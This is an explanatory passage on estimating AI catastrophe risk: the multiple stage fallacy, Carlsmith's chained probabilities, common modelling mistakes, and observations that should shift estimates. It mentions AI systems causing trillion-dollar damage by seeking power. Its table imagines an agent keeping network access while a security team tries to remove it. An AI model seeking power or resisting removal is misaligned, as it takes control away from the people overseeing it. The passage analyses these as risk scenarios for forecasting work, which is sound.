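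The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the standard objection to estimates like Carlsmith's in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

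Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates. First, people don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster thought, so the last two should look easier. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* makes the related point that splitting a claim into 20 closely linked parts, giving each a 95% chance and treating them as independent makes the claim seem only 36% likely, even if its true probability is 90%.

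The reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, and that when an argument has few premises, it can be hard to see how much must be true for its conclusion to hold. In a Facebook discussion quoted below Yudkowsky's post, a forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used this method "all the time". In an appendix, Carlsmith reduced his six links to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen without every link being true, and would add a percentage point or two for that.

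*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite error, where listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely. With ten independent routes, giving each a 5% chance instead of 1% raises the outcome's probability from about 10% to 40%.

A later exchange shows why the dispute is hard to settle. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, and said he had conditioned each one on the stages before it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that intending to condition them isn't enough, and that the stages left out routes such as misuse and gradual disempowerment. The blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8%, so leaving it out of the 2.6% is a mistake only if a reader takes that figure for the total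 risk from AI.

Yudkowsky's point about conditioning is the most serious one for Carlsmith's estimate, and it matters most at link 5. That link assumes AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, despite earlier warnings. Institutions that allowed this may be worse at controlling AI than anyone had thought, so Carlsmith's 40% could be too low. But such a disaster could also provoke a much stronger response than the earlier warnings did, in which case the superforecasters' 5% might be closer. Multiplying the probabilities can't settle which version is right, so a modeller should write out both before choosing a number.

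### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Some models count the speed of AI twice. Five million copies that write 100 tokens a second produce as much text as about 60 million people thinking at normal speed. If those 60 million are then also treated as working at 12 times human speed, the calculation requires 12 times as many tokens as the hardware can produce. Converting the claimed workforce back into tokens per second shows the error.

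Another mistake is to use a definition as a forecast. Readers can spot this when the only support for a date or a number of copies is a thought experiment that assumes it, such as Amodei's about 50 million geniuses.

A risk model can also treat a benchmark horizon as the length of time agents can work alone. Its timetable will then contain 27-hour jobs and no human working time. People often stepped in during the agents' work at OpenAI, so a timetable for similar work needs to include human working time and the time agents spend waiting for people.

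It is hard to spot when a model treats linked assumptions as independent, because each probability may look reasonable on its own. A useful check is to suppose that one assumption is true and ask whether the probabilities of the others should change. If the model never changes them, the modeller has probably assumed independence without defending it.

The last common mistake is to hold defenders and institutions fixed, so that attackers' abilities grow every year while repair times, staffing and laws stay as they are today. In the hospital example, if hospitals searched their own networks with AI and halved the agents' success rate, the worst case would fall from 6,000 hospital-days to 3,000. If they also kept backups that agents couldn't reach and recovered in three days, it would fall to 300. It would be just as wrong to assume that every hospital will do this immediately, since many are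 slow to install even ordinary updates.

### What should change the estimates

Before looking at new evidence, a modeller should write down how each possible result would change their estimate. Suppose they give the planning assumption a 50% chance of being true, and would move to 80% if agents passed a coming test and 30% if agents failed. These numbers are consistent only if the modeller expects agents to pass with 40% probability, since 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. If they think a pass is more likely than that, their present estimate is too low. Similarly, *Predictable updating about AI risk* points out that nobody should think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later rise tenfold.

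The table gives one observation in each direction for each assumption.

| Assumption | Should raise the estimate | Should lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Graders who don't know which papers are AI-written accept AI and human papers on the same unpublished questions equally often | Benchmark scores rise for another year, but new models do no better at designing experiments or choosing research directions |
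| Planning | In a month-long exercise, an agent keeps its access to a company's network while a security team tries to remove it, and nobody gives the agent new instructions | Agents complete ever longer benchmark tasks but lose such exercises once the security team starts to respond |
| Numbers | An agent running the best model comes to need less than one H100-equivalent | It comes to need more than four, because models grow or agents work with longer texts |

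The observations about numbers concern only how many copies can run. Testing whether more copies can solve harder problems would require comparing 100 agents with 10,000, giving each group the same model, problems and total number of tokens.
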